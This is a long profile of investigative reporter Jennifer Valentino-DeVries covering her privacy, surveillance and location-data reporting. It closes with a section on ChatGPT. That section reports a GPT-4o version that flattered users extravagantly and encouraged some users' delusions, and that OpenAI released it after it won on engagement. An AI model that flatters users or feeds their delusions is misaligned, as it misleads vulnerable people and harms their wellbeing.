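# Jennifer Valentino-DeVries: investigative reporting on tracking, surveillance and AI chatbots

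## Career and the Wall Street Journal's "What They Know" series

Jennifer Valentino-DeVries is an American investigative reporter at The New York Times who covers technology, privacy and surveillance. She worked for more than a decade at The Wall Street Journal, where she helped report "What They Know", a series on digital privacy that began in 2010, and she has been on the Times's investigations desk since about 2018. At the Times she has written about phone location data and shared in a 2022 Pulitzer Prize. She and Kashmir Hill also published two articles there on ChatGPT and its users' mental health, in November 2025 and January 2026. She had by then spent fifteen years reporting on what companies' software does to people who cannot see how it works, and the ChatGPT articles brought her into the debate over how much harm AI products do and how much their makers know about it.

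### Early career and the move to the Times

Valentino-DeVries comes from Texas and studied at the University of Texas at Austin, where she was managing editor of the student newspaper, The Daily Texan. She also holds a master's degree in public policy from Princeton. Her first job in journalism was on the copy desk of The Houston Chronicle. She also interned for The Associated Press, for which she once covered an elephant soccer game in Bangkok. Gabriel Dance, then a deputy investigations editor at the Times, gave these details in a note announcing her hiring. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, reprinted the note.

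She started at the Journal on its website's night production desk. *Two WSJ reporters added to its data team* (Roush, 2016) includes a staff memo in which Mike Siconolfi, the Journal's investigations editor, describes her later roles. She worked on the News Hub team, helped cover the 2008 Olympics from Beijing, and became lead writer and editor of the technology blog, Digits. From 2010 to 2013 she was what Siconolfi called a key member of the "What They Know" team, and she then covered computer security, surveillance and the law. In January 2016 she moved to the data team, whose reporters build stories from large sets of records.

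She left the Journal at the end of 2016 and helped launch the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which works on free-speech law. She then reported on Facebook for ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, before the Times hired her. Talking Biz News dates Dance's announcement only to a Wednesday, but the post has a lower number than one from July 26, 2018, so it probably dates from the middle of that year or a little before. Dance described her beat as technology, social media platforms and artificial intelligence, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

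### How "What They Know" worked

Journal reporter Julia Angwin led the series. For its first article, "The Web's New Gold Mine: Your Secrets", published in July 2010, she approached Ashkan Soltani, a privacy researcher who had already studied online tracking. Soltani says in *Wall Street Journal’s “What They Know” Series* that, as technical consultant, he built software that automatically visited websites and recorded which tracking tools each one installed, and how often. This allowed the reporters to measure a practice that most readers had never noticed.

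The tool they encountered most often was the cookie, a small text file that a website stores on a visitor's computer and later reads. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the site's owner, usually an advertising network, whose ads or code appear on many sites. Because the network can read the same cookie on all those sites, it can record which ones a person visits. Angwin opened the first article with a cookie on the computer of a woman in Nashville. It contained only a string of characters, but the company behind it had linked that string to her age, city and favorite films, and the profile was for sale for a tenth of a penny.

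Later stories applied the same kind of count to children's websites and phone apps. Fifty sites popular with American children and teenagers together placed 4,123 cookies and other trackers on the team's test computer, about 82 per site. Soltani worked with other researchers, including David Campbell of the firm Electric Alchemy, on a way to detect what data phone apps were sending. Of 101 popular apps, 56 passed the phone's unique ID number to other companies without the user's awareness or consent, 47 transmitted its location in some way, and five sent age, gender or other personal details. Such counts show that data left the device but are much weaker evidence of what the receiving company did with it. To learn that, the reporters needed documents or people willing to talk.

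Because users can delete cookies, the industry had a reason to look for a more durable way to track them. One method was device fingerprinting, which recognises a phone or computer by its combination of settings, without storing a file on it. Any browser reveals details such as its version, the screen size, the time zone and the installed fonts. Millions of people share each of these, but very few share them all, so the combination can identify a device even after its user clears cookies. In a front-page story that Angwin includes in her portfolio, David Norris, the chief executive of a start-up called BlueCava, dismissed tracking cookies as "a joke". His company had identified 200 million devices and expected to reach one billion by the end of the following year, out of an estimated ten billion in the world. Those figures were BlueCava's own, and the company had a commercial interest in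 quoting large ones. Norris wanted to run a kind of credit bureau in which every device had a reputation based on its user's browsing, shopping and demographics.

The fingerprinting story was part of the series but should not be credited to Valentino-DeVries in particular. She is clearly credited on three other investigations, into police phone trackers, Google's handling of Safari, and online prices.

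### Stingrays and the FBI's objections

The Journal team also covered tracking by governments. Angwin reported that state and federal authorities were following thousands of Americans a year through their cellphones, often with little oversight from judges. In September 2011 Valentino-DeVries wrote about the stingray, one of the devices that make this tracking possible. IAPP (2011), the newsletter of an association of privacy professionals, named her as the article's reporter.

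A stingray imitates a cell tower. Phones constantly look for the nearest tower and register with it, so a phone within range connects to the stingray, and the operator measures its signal strength. Repeating the measurement from different spots narrows down the phone's location. This works whenever the phone is on, even if the owner isn't making a call. Bohm (2011), in *You're Getting Warmer*, a post for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes two uses from the Journal's account. Agents can find a phone whose number they already know, or they can collect the numbers of all the phones at a place, including those of bystanders, to work out who is there.

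Her example was the prosecution of Daniel Rigmaiden in federal court in Arizona for allegedly filing fraudulent tax returns. Investigators had used such a device to find the broadband card that connected his computer to the cellular network. Rigmaiden argued that doing so without a warrant violated the Constitution. He asked for details of the equipment, but prosecutors refused to provide them.

The FBI (2013) later released its emails with the Journal about the stingray article. The bureau blacked out the reporter's name, but she is evidently Valentino-DeVries. She first wrote on September 9, 2011, asking which court orders agents needed, whether the bureau deleted the data afterwards, and how often it used the devices. She added that she did not want to quote only the ACLU. Eleven days later she sent the bureau a list of sentences and paragraphs from her draft and asked it to point out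 any factual errors, explaining that the paper did not like to surprise the subjects of its stories.

The FBI raised several objections, and three led to changes. Her draft said police used such technologies "often without a warrant". The bureau called this misleading because its agents always had some court order, though not always a warrant. She changed the phrase to the more exact "often without a search warrant". The bureau also objected to a sentence in which it said that no warrant was required and that standards varied from place to place. In the vaguer replacement, the FBI said it obtained appropriate court approval. Her draft had also called the devices "so secret" that the FBI deleted the data they gathered. The revised text called them "so critical" and said the FBI deleted the data to keep suspects from learning what the devices could do.

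The legal argument remained after editing. Justice Department and FBI lawyers classed stingrays with pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials but not the conversations. To use a pen register, investigators need to show only that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, a much lower standard than the probable cause required for a search warrant. Courts disagreed about whether the comparison holds for a device that reveals a person's location. Some judges wanted a somewhat stronger showing for location, and others wanted a warrant. The FBI told Valentino-DeVries that its policy was to get a warrant if the equipment might reveal a person somewhere they could reasonably expect privacy.

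The deletion policy went back to the 1990s. The bureau said it used stingray data only as a lead, never as evidence at trial, and so had no need to keep it. A defendant could object that once the data is deleted, nobody can check how broad the search was or who else it affected. *Stingray Bites Man. Will the Fourth Amendment Bite Back?* (2011), a post by the law firm ZwillGen, cited the Journal ahead of an October hearing at which the government planned to argue for keeping the tool's workings from defendants and the public. The ACLU then filed a brief in the case, objecting that the government was hiding the technology even from the courts. Valentino-DeVries's question about how often the FBI used stingrays seems to have gone unanswered, because the passages she sent for checking contain no figure.

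### Google and the Safari cookie block

On February 17, 2012, Angwin and Valentino-DeVries reported that Google had been bypassing a privacy setting in Safari, Apple's web browser. Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, had discovered the code, and Soltani independently confirmed the finding for the Journal. According to *Google's iPhone Tracking*, the Benton Institute's digest of the article, Soltani found that ads on 22 of the 100 most popular websites installed Google's tracking code on a test computer, and ads on 23 installed it on an iPhone.

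Safari's default was to refuse third-party cookies, with an exception for companies whose content the user had actually interacted with, for instance by clicking on an ad. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a digital rights group, explained how Google used that exception:

1. Google wanted to show people in its ads which friends had clicked its "+1" button, a rival to Facebook's "like". To do that it had to pass information from google.com to doubleclick.net, the domain of its advertising network, and Safari was blocking the necessary cookie.
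2. Google placed code inside its DoubleClick ads that submitted an invisible form. The user saw nothing and clicked nothing, but Safari registered an interaction with DoubleClick and accepted a cookie.
3. With one cookie from that domain in place, Safari stopped blocking the others. DoubleClick could now set its main identifying cookie, the one that follows people across sites.

Mayer also requested the ads under 400 different browser identities, and only Safari received the form-submitting code. That makes it very hard to believe that the workaround was an accident, but the EFF judged that the tracking that resulted from it was probably an unintended side effect.

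Google disabled the code after the Journal contacted it, but it disputed the article. "The Journal mischaracterizes what happened and why," the company said in a statement, which iClarified's *Google Responds to Allegations of Circumventing MobileSafari Privacy Settings* (2012) quoted at greater length. Google said it had used known features of Safari to provide services that signed-in users had switched on, and that the advertising cookies collected no personal information. Gruber (2012), who writes a blog about Apple, thought the Journal had sensationalized the story but added that Google did not come out of it looking good. Danny Sullivan of the site Search Engine Land had doubts about the Journal's use of the word "tracking" but considered the bypass itself bad. Ryan Chittum, a former Journal reporter, sided with the paper in CJR's *The WSJ Exposes Google’s Tracking Hack* (2012).

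The critics had a point about one phrase, the article's description of people "who intended for that kind of monitoring to be blocked". Most Safari users had probably never looked at the setting, so the intention was more Apple's than theirs. But Google's reply didn't mention its own help page, where it had told Safari users that the browser's default did the same job as opting out of the advertising cookie. That advice misled anyone who relied on it, whatever Google's engineers intended.

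This statement became the center of the government's case. In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC (2012) called it the largest penalty it had ever obtained for violation of one of its orders. Google had accepted the order in October 2011 to settle a complaint about its social network Buzz, and the order barred it from misrepresenting how much control people had over their data. The charge over Safari was therefore that Google had misled users in violation of that order. The FTC did not establish that bypassing a browser setting is unlawful in itself, and a company without such an order, or without such a help page, might not have faced a comparable penalty.

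The commissioners approved the settlement by four votes to one. J. Thomas Rosch dissented because the agreement let Google deny liability. The settlement also required Google to disable the cookies. A federal court in California approved the terms in November, which the FTC called a clear victory for consumers. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, dated public scrutiny of the practice to the Journal's article. Several people share the credit, though. Mayer found the code, Soltani checked it, and the two reporters brought it to the attention of the public and Google.

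### Different prices for different shoppers

Valentino-DeVries, Jeremy Singer-Vine and Soltani investigated online pricing for an article published on December 24, 2012. They had to infer how shops set their prices from the prices shown to customers, because the calculations ran on the shops' servers, which outsiders could not inspect. In the Safari case, the researchers had been able to read the incriminating code because it ran in the user's browser.

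In such a test, the tester requests the same product page repeatedly, changing one detail about the apparent shopper, such as location or browser type, and keeping everything else the same. If the price changes whenever that detail does, and not otherwise, the shop is probably using that detail or something closely tied to it. The tester needs repeated requests because shops also change prices for everybody, and some run trials that randomly vary what shoppers see. Soltani, who helped with the reverse engineering, wrote that the team identified several companies that consistently varied prices or offers based on characteristics they could discover about a visitor.

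The best-known example was the office-supplies chain Staples, whose website estimated each shopper's location and showed different prices in different places. People who lived within about 20 miles of a rival's store usually saw the lower price. Staples replied that its prices varied by location for several reasons, including its costs of doing business. TechCentral later credited the Journal with discovering the practice.

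The tests could show that Staples' prices varied with location and that distance from a competitor fitted the pattern well, but they could not reveal the formula or rule out other factors. The same caution applies to the article's most uncomfortable finding, that areas with the discount tended to have higher incomes than areas without it. Rival stores may be more common in richer areas, in which case a rule based on competitors would charge poorer people more even if no one at Staples had looked at income. The effect on customers who pay more is the same either way, but the finding does not support an accusation that the company intended it.

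Researchers at Northeastern University later ran experiments on shopping sites. Among ten general retailers, they found personalization only at Home Depot. On the travel site Travelocity, they saw evidence consistent with lower prices for people on Apple's mobile devices. These findings do not contradict the Journal's, because retailers can change their systems in two years and such a test detects only the differences that its simulated shoppers happen to trigger. They do suggest that the practice was less widespread than readers of the 2012 article might have feared. No penalty followed like the one over Safari. Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits* (2014) pointed out that the practices were legal. When that article appeared, the FTC had just appointed Soltani as its chief technologist.

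### Reception and awards

In 2011 "What They Know" won a Gerald Loeb Award, a leading American prize for business journalism, in the online enterprise category. Dance mentioned the award when he introduced Valentino-DeVries to the Times, but her share in it is not entirely clear. UCLA Anderson School of Management (2011), which runs the awards, named seven winners in its press release, including Angwin but not Valentino-DeVries. A longer list of the winning team has twelve names, including hers.

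The series missed the Pulitzer shortlist that year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EPIC Honors Wall Street Journal for “What They Know” Series* quoted a former Journal staff member who was surprised, because the reporting had set off government investigations. The former staff member had heard that some of the companies objected loudly, and had noticed corrections on a couple of the stories, though none seemed major. In 2012 the Journal's staff became a finalist in explanatory reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes praised a "tenacious exploration" of how companies and public officials harvest personal information from phones and computers, and IAPP's *Data Collection Coverage Gets Pulitzer Nod* (2012) identified the work as "What They Know". David Kocieniewski won the prize for a series on how wealthy Americans and corporations avoid taxes.

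Valentino-DeVries's clearest individual credit is for a separate series, "Censorship Inc.", which described how Iran, Egypt, Libya and Syria used Western and Chinese technology to spy on dissidents, track mobile phones and censor the web. The Overseas Press Club's *Best international business news reporting in newspapers* lists her as one of ten Journal reporters who shared the Malcolm Forbes Award for 2011 for the series.

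### Tools, sources and her own privacy

Valentino-DeVries described her methods in a New York Times interview, *Taking Steps to Maximize Privacy While Covering the Lack of It* (2019). She played down the idea that investigative reporters have secret techniques and said her advantage was having time to go through thousands of records, or to contact dozens of people before one agreed to talk. Almost every article she published brought in useful tips for the next one, some of them through SecureDrop, an encrypted system for sending material to journalists anonymously.

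She also tests products herself. Executives tend to repeat that their company is committed to privacy, and she finds it easier to get past that answer when she has already seen a website's code sending location data to dozens of advertising firms. She often uses the developer tools in Google's Chrome browser, which show the traffic between a page and outside servers. When the code is harder to read, she relies on colleagues, and she credited Michael Keller and Aaron Krolik with the technical work on what mobile apps transmit.

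Protecting sources had become simpler since she began covering technology in 2010. Her computer security contacts then used special chat programs over Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom. She could not have persuaded most people to set that up. By 2019, many sources already knew Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She still worried about mistakes, such as backing up encrypted messages to an iCloud account, and sometimes preferred to meet in person and leave her phone at home.

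Her own privacy precautions were moderate. She was on Facebook and Twitter, used Google and Slack, and thought it unrealistic to ask people to give up technology for the sake of privacy. She regularly checked her phone's location settings, blocked online trackers and had removed her name from several data brokers' lists. She avoided DNA tests and home voice assistants, although both appealed to her, because she considered genetic information and recordings from inside her home too sensitive to hand over. She said none of this fully protected her. She recommended a password manager to people worried about hackers, but had no comparable tool for those worried about what companies do with their data. She thought much of the remedy for that would have to come from changes in consumer protection law.

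## Phone location data and police records at The New York Times

At the Journal, Valentino-DeVries had written about stingrays, devices that police use to find phones, and she continued to cover phone tracking after she left. In the spring of 2018 she reported that law enforcement was getting data from the major American phone carriers through two companies, LocationSmart and Securus, and that officers were using it to track people without warrants. Tips followed, and her sources told her that the market in location data had grown rapidly within a couple of years and now served far more than the local advertising she had covered earlier. She gave this account in a December 2018 question-and-answer session on Reddit, under the account name thenewyorktimes.

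The tips led to "Your Apps Know Where You Were Last Night, and They're Not Keeping It Secret", which the Times published on December 10, 2018. Valentino-DeVries shared the byline with Natasha Singer, Michael H. Keller and Aaron Krolik, and the technology news site The Markup later credited her with leading the team.

### How apps collect and sell location data

Location data usually leaves a phone through ready-made code that a location data company supplies to app developers. Developers who add the code to their apps get something in return, such as payment for the data, a share of advertising money or free mapping services. Once the user lets the app see the phone's location, the code can send the company a stream of coordinates and times, labeled with an ID number instead of a name. Other developers collect the data on their own servers and sell it from there.

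Advertisers were the main buyers of location data. One company told the reporters that it showed ads for personal-injury lawyers to people in emergency rooms, and ads for defense lawyers to people who had been in jails or at bail bondsmen. Hedge funds also bought data to learn about consumer behavior. The funds don't need to know who the shoppers are, but the data they buy either contains or is derived from records of individual phones' movements.

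At least 75 companies received precise locations from apps, and several of them claimed to track up to 200 million devices in the United States, about half of those in use in 2017. The 200 million figure came from companies that used their reach as a selling point. Axios' *NYT investigation reveals how apps share your every step* (2018) also reported that the analysis firm MightySignal found location-sharing code in more than 1,000 prominent apps. Axios described a $21 billion forecast for the year as sales of location data, but according to Fortune (2018), the forecast was for location-targeted advertising, a much broader business.

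The team also ran its own tests on the Android and iPhone versions of ten apps. Mondaq's *Big Privacy Surprise* reproduces part of the team's account of the method. Academics or people in the industry had flagged nine of the apps to the reporters, and the tenth was the Times's own. The reporters searched the outgoing traffic for the latitude and longitude of the test location and for the IDs of known Wi-Fi networks, which also reveal a phone's location. They counted a transmission only if it was precise enough to place the phone in the correct building, and they excluded recipients that only provided services such as fraud prevention. The Times app sent no precise location, but it sent advertising companies a rough one that placed the phone in New York City.

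Valentino-DeVries's "spot tests", as she called them, covered nine apps that someone already suspected, so they cannot show how common the practice is. The tests also missed every sale made from a developer's own servers. She therefore refused to give readers a list of apps to delete, because it might have made them feel safer than they were.

One of the reporters obtained better evidence from inside the industry, a company's internal database from 2017 with records from more than 1.2 million phones. It located some of them to within a few yards, thousands of times a day. According to *Your Apps Know Where You Were Last Night*, the team's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, ordinary mapping software could not handle that much data quickly, so a Times journalist wrote a program that could. The maps showed phones at Planned Parenthood clinics, houses of worship, jails, schools and military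 bases.

### From a nameless trail to a name

The companies defended the trade by saying that users had consented and that the data was anonymous. The reporters tested the claim of anonymity using one phone's location records from upstate New York. The records contained about 8,600 readings over four months, or one every 21 minutes on average, according to TNW's *All those free apps on your phone are tracking your location* (2018).

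A phone's location records don't include its owner's name, but they show where the phone is at night, which is almost certainly the owner's home. Public records list who lives at that address. If several people do, where the phone regularly goes during the day can usually show which of them owns it. One phone regularly went to a school, and only Lisa Magrin, a teacher, both lived at the phone's nighttime address and worked at that school. Once the phone was linked to her, the rest of its records showed where else she had been, including the gym and an ex-boyfriend's home.

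The reporters asked people for permission to look them up, rather than starting from the nameless trail. Valentino-DeVries knew of Magrin through a relative. Magrin told them where to look, and they found the phone that matched. A jealous former partner could search the same way, starting from an address he already knew. When the team looked for a man at the address he had given them, they found a phone that turned out to be his wife's, and they stopped until she agreed.

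A separate Times project, which did not involve Valentino-DeVries, came closer to a blind test. In December 2019 the paper's Opinion section began "One Nation, Tracked", by Stuart A. Thompson and Charlie Warzel, which used a different file covering 12 million phones over several months in 2016 and 2017. Its journalists noticed a phone that usually went to Microsoft but spent one Tuesday afternoon at Amazon. According to MacRumors' *NYT Investigation Reveals How Easily Smartphone Location Data Can Be Used* (2019), they identified the owner within minutes and found that he or she had started a job at Amazon the following month.

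Research suggests that the successful matches were typical rather than lucky. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge calculated how many American workers share the same combination of home and workplace. When both places are known to the census block, often a single city block, the median is one, so the typical worker shares the pair with nobody. The median rises to 21 for census tracts, which are larger, and to 34,980 for counties. The Times's database was far more precise than a census block.

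Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, found that four random points from a person's trail were enough to single out 98 percent of people in three months of phone records from a million people. Each point consisted of an hour and a cell antenna, and a person was singled out if no one else's trail contained all four. The study tested an argument, made by some researchers and people in the industry, that individuals can't be singled out once a dataset is large enough. One estimate was that four known times and places would single out only about 1 percent of people in a file of some 20 million.

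To estimate the share of unique trails in a dataset of 60 million people, they built a statistical model, which gave 93 percent. They also calculated a minimum without the model. The share falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the current rate of decline must underestimate it. This method gave minimums of 22 percent for four points and 87 percent for five. The exact risk is uncertain, but even 22 percent of the dataset would be about 13 million people.

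The 1 percent estimate rested on the odd assumption that everyone without a unique trail shares it with exactly one other person. When Farzanehfar and colleagues applied the same method to their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of a million people, but the true figure was about 70 percent. Their records were also coarse, with a resolution of about a square kilometer and an hour.

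To identify the person behind a unique location trail, someone has to know a few of its points from another source. For most people, home and work are easy to find. One company in the investigation tried to hide each person's home by scrambling positions within a 1,000-foot box around it, placed off-center so that the home wouldn't be in the middle. Valentino-DeVries thought this was a real attempt to address the problem, but other points on the trail could still be used to identify the person.

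The companies had a stronger formal argument on consent, because users had tapped a button to allow location tracking. Apps including The Weather Channel and theScore, a sports app, also replied that their privacy policies disclosed the sharing. But the message beside the button typically offered a benefit such as better weather alerts. It seldom mentioned advertising and almost never mentioned that the data might be sold for other purposes. Some companies that the reporters knew were passing data to financial firms described this in their policies with phrases such as "business purposes", so a user who read the whole policy would still not have learned that a hedge fund was a customer.

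As far as Valentino-DeVries's team could tell, all of this was legal. She found no employee or client who had used the data to stalk anyone, but she thought it likely that someone had. People in the industry complained that the article was not news and that only the clueless were unaware of the tracking. She replied on Reddit that many readers vaguely knew companies tracked them but were still surprised by the details.

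### Sensorvault and geofence warrants

Police also wanted phone location records, and Google had the largest collection. In April 2019, Valentino-DeVries described Sensorvault, Google's internal database of users' past locations, in "Tracking Phones, Google Is a Dragnet for the Police". The database held detailed records from at least hundreds of millions of devices, going back nearly a decade. Google used GPS, cell towers, Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth beacons to record a phone's location, even when its owner was not using it.

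Most searches of phone records begin with a suspect. A geofence warrant begins with a place and a time, and asks who was there. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how this worked after a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019:

1. Police drew a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union. Google gave them the location of every phone inside it from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after, without names.
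2. Officers shortened the list. For the phones still on it, Google supplied two hours of movements, including those outside the circle.
3. Officers shortened the list again, and Google gave them names and phone numbers for three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom federal prosecutors charged with the robbery.

Google withheld names until the third step to protect bystanders, but Magrin's example suggests that this protection was weak. The second step gave police a location trail outside the circle, and if that trail ended at a house, they might work out a name without asking Google.

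The EFF objected that the warrants treated everyone nearby as a suspect. Officers often justified a request by saying that Americans own cellphones and that Google holds data on many of them, which would be true for any crime. Many warrants listed coordinates without a map, so a judge could not easily see how many homes the area covered. Police also used the technique for nonviolent crimes. Minnesota Public Radio found that officers in the state had used it to investigate the thefts of a pickup truck and of $650 worth of tires.

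Valentino-DeVries reported that Google had received as many as 180 requests in a single week. According to the *Chatrie* opinion, Google got its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The 2020 total averages over 210 a week, which is higher than the peak she had reported a year earlier. It is much less clear how often the warrants led police to the right person, an uncertainty the Court noted.

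Google did not dispute that it supplied the data. Stanford CIS's *Tracking Phones, Google Is a Dragnet for the Police* quotes a statement from Richard Salgado, who ran Google's dealings with law enforcement, saying that the company sought to "vigorously protect the privacy of our users" while helping the police with their important work. He said Google handed over identifying information only where the law required it. That claim covers the third step, but not the location trails without names that Google supplied in the first two. Later that month, the heads of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Google to ask about the database, StateScoop's *Congress wants answers from Google on location database used by law enforcement* reported.

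### The arrest of Jorge Molina

The article's main example was a police mistake. Shortly after midnight on March 14, 2018, someone in a white Honda shot and killed Joseph Knight outside his apartment in Avondale, near Phoenix. Surveillance video showed the car but not its license plate. After a week without a lead, police prepared a geofence warrant for phones that had traveled the same route as the Honda, and Google returned four accounts. One belonged to Jorge Molina, a 23-year-old warehouse worker who owned a white Honda. Whoever was using the account had searched for "shooting in Avondale" on the night of the shooting.

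Police arrested Molina at work on December 13. They told him they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene, according to a police report quoted in Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder*. They actually knew only that a device logged in to his Google account had been there. An account can be open on several devices at once, and Molina's lawsuit says his mother's former partner was using an old phone of Molina's that was still signed in. The same man sometimes drove the Honda, and police had records of this weeks before the arrest. Google's data had also put Molina in Scottsdale on another day, when his debit card was being used at a Walmart across town.

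Molina's alibi emerged in less than a day. Text messages and Uber receipts showed that he had been at home with a friend. Her driver arrived at 12:08 a.m., and she said goodbye to Molina at about 12:11. The shooting took place two miles away at 12:12. According to the lawsuit, the detective texted a prosecutor around noon on December 14 to recommend Molina's release, but the jail held him until December 19. Meanwhile, the police issued a press release naming him as the suspect.

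Prosecutors never charged him. He lost his job and then his car, which police had impounded and he could no longer afford. He also dropped out of school. 12 News' *Avondale police arrested wrong man in 2018 murder using Google data* credited Valentino-DeVries with finding that the case had collapsed. In December 2019 he sued the city and its police for $1.5 million.

Location data identified Magrin far more reliably than Molina because hers covered four months of nights and working days, enough to show whose phone it was. A few minutes near a crime scene show only that a phone was there, and police still have to find out who was carrying it. The warrant gave the Avondale detectives a useful lead to a car and an account that another man was using, but they treated it as proof against the account's owner.

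### What happened to the data

In July 2025 Google began storing location history on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it says it can therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie* that police carry out a search when they obtain such records, even if the records cover only a couple of hours, so the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies.

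Much of the argument was about consent. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule that people generally lose their constitutional claim to privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. Chatrie had switched the location service on, so the government argued that he had voluntarily shared his movements. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that Google repeatedly pressed users to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell users in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the government might get the data. Valentino-DeVries and her colleagues had made much the same complaint about weather apps in 2018.

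The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that "not one iota of the majority opinion will affect the outcome", because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. He also thought the case was pointless now that Google had changed how it stored the data. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that the ruling will probably not help Chatrie, but says it matters because many other apps still keep location records that police could demand. It remains unclear whether any geofence warrant can be constitutional. The case went back to the federal appeals court in Richmond, which had scheduled a new argument by October, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

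The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so the decision does not stop companies from selling location data to one another. Action against the sellers has mostly relied on consumer protection law. A month after the 2018 article, the Los Angeles city attorney sued the IBM-owned operator of the Weather Channel app for misleading users about what happened to their data. Dazio reported for the Associated Press that the company settled in August 2020 by agreeing to change how it informed users. The settlement dealt with disclosure and put few limits on the business itself, and the law firm Proskauer called it "quite narrow" in *Eclipsed by Evolving Law, Policy and Technology, Seminal Mobile Location Data Case* (2020).

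In January 2024, the FTC announced an order barring the data broker X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data on visits to sensitive places such as clinics and houses of worship. Joseph Cox of Vice had earlier found that X-Mode supplied the US military with data from sources including a Muslim prayer app.

### Deaths in police custody

Valentino-DeVries also counted cases in police records, as she later did in her reporting on ChatGPT. After George Floyd died under a Minneapolis officer's knee in May 2020, she and three colleagues, Mike Baker, Manny Fernandez and Michael LaForgia, looked for other people who had died in custody after saying "I can't breathe". They started with about eight known cases and found more than 70 from the previous decade. A police department can attribute one such death to the person's health or drug use, but it is harder to explain 70 that way when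 they happened in many different places and each person had given the same warning.

The total is a minimum, because the reporters could find a case only if a recording, a witness or a document had preserved the words. It also does not show what killed each person, a question that led to the next investigation. In May 2021 she and LaForgia reported that medical examiners, police officials or officers' defenders had cited sickle cell trait as a cause or major factor in dozens of deaths of Black people in custody, many of whom officers had forcibly restrained. People have the trait when they inherit one copy of the gene that causes sickle cell disease. It is usually harmless and is most common among Black Americans. Prosecutors have little reason to examine what the officers did if the official cause of death is an inherited trait.

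She then shared the 2022 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting, which the Times won for a series on fatal traffic stops. The Times found that over five years, police had killed more than 400 drivers and passengers who had no gun or knife and were not being pursued for a violent crime. The prize went to the newspaper's staff, so it does not show who reported which part.

In February 2024 she returned to reporting on technology companies, working with Keller, her colleague from the location investigation. They examined Instagram accounts that parents, mostly mothers, ran for young daughters who worked as influencers. Many of the accounts had large numbers of adult male followers, and some parents sold them photos or access to exclusive chats.

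## How OpenAI handled a ChatGPT that flattered its users

Valentino-DeVries began reporting on ChatGPT with a November 2025 article she wrote with Kashmir Hill, a Times colleague who had been covering the subject for months. Hill's "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling" had come out in June, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) and Longreads (2025) both credit it to Hill alone. The people she wrote about included a Manhattan accountant who had come to believe, while talking to ChatGPT, that he lived in a computer simulation. ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that some distressed users email Hill, and described her as "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*.

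In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) examined how OpenAI came to release a chatbot that encouraged some people's delusions, and what the company did once it knew. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they were afraid of losing their jobs. The reporters needed these sources because Valentino-DeVries could not test the story from outside, the way she had tested phone apps and shopping sites. Only OpenAI had the unreleased versions of the model and the results of its trials.

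The Times is also suing OpenAI. In December 2023 it accused the company and Microsoft of unlawfully using its journalism to build AI products. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, is hearing the case along with similar ones from other publishers and authors. The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted work counts as fair use, which needs no permission. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide that without a trial. He then accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, but had not ruled by November 11, when Hendrix (2026) reported on them in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The publishers say the case covers 10.8 million works. OpenAI has quoted 20 of the briefs in its favor, including one from the US government, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

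The copyright suit puts the newspaper in a costly dispute with a company it was investigating, though the suit is unrelated to mental health. The dispute matters less than it otherwise would because OpenAI had published its own account of the central episode six months before the article, and the two accounts agree on most of it.

### How the flattering version won

In the spring of 2025, most ChatGPT users were talking to a model called GPT-4o. That March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began to get strange emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it. OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

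Engineers were meanwhile preparing the next update. They made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing how they behaved. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return rates had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley said that when OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023, some colleagues had wondered why it would matter whether people used the product at all.

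As a final check, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH out in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25.

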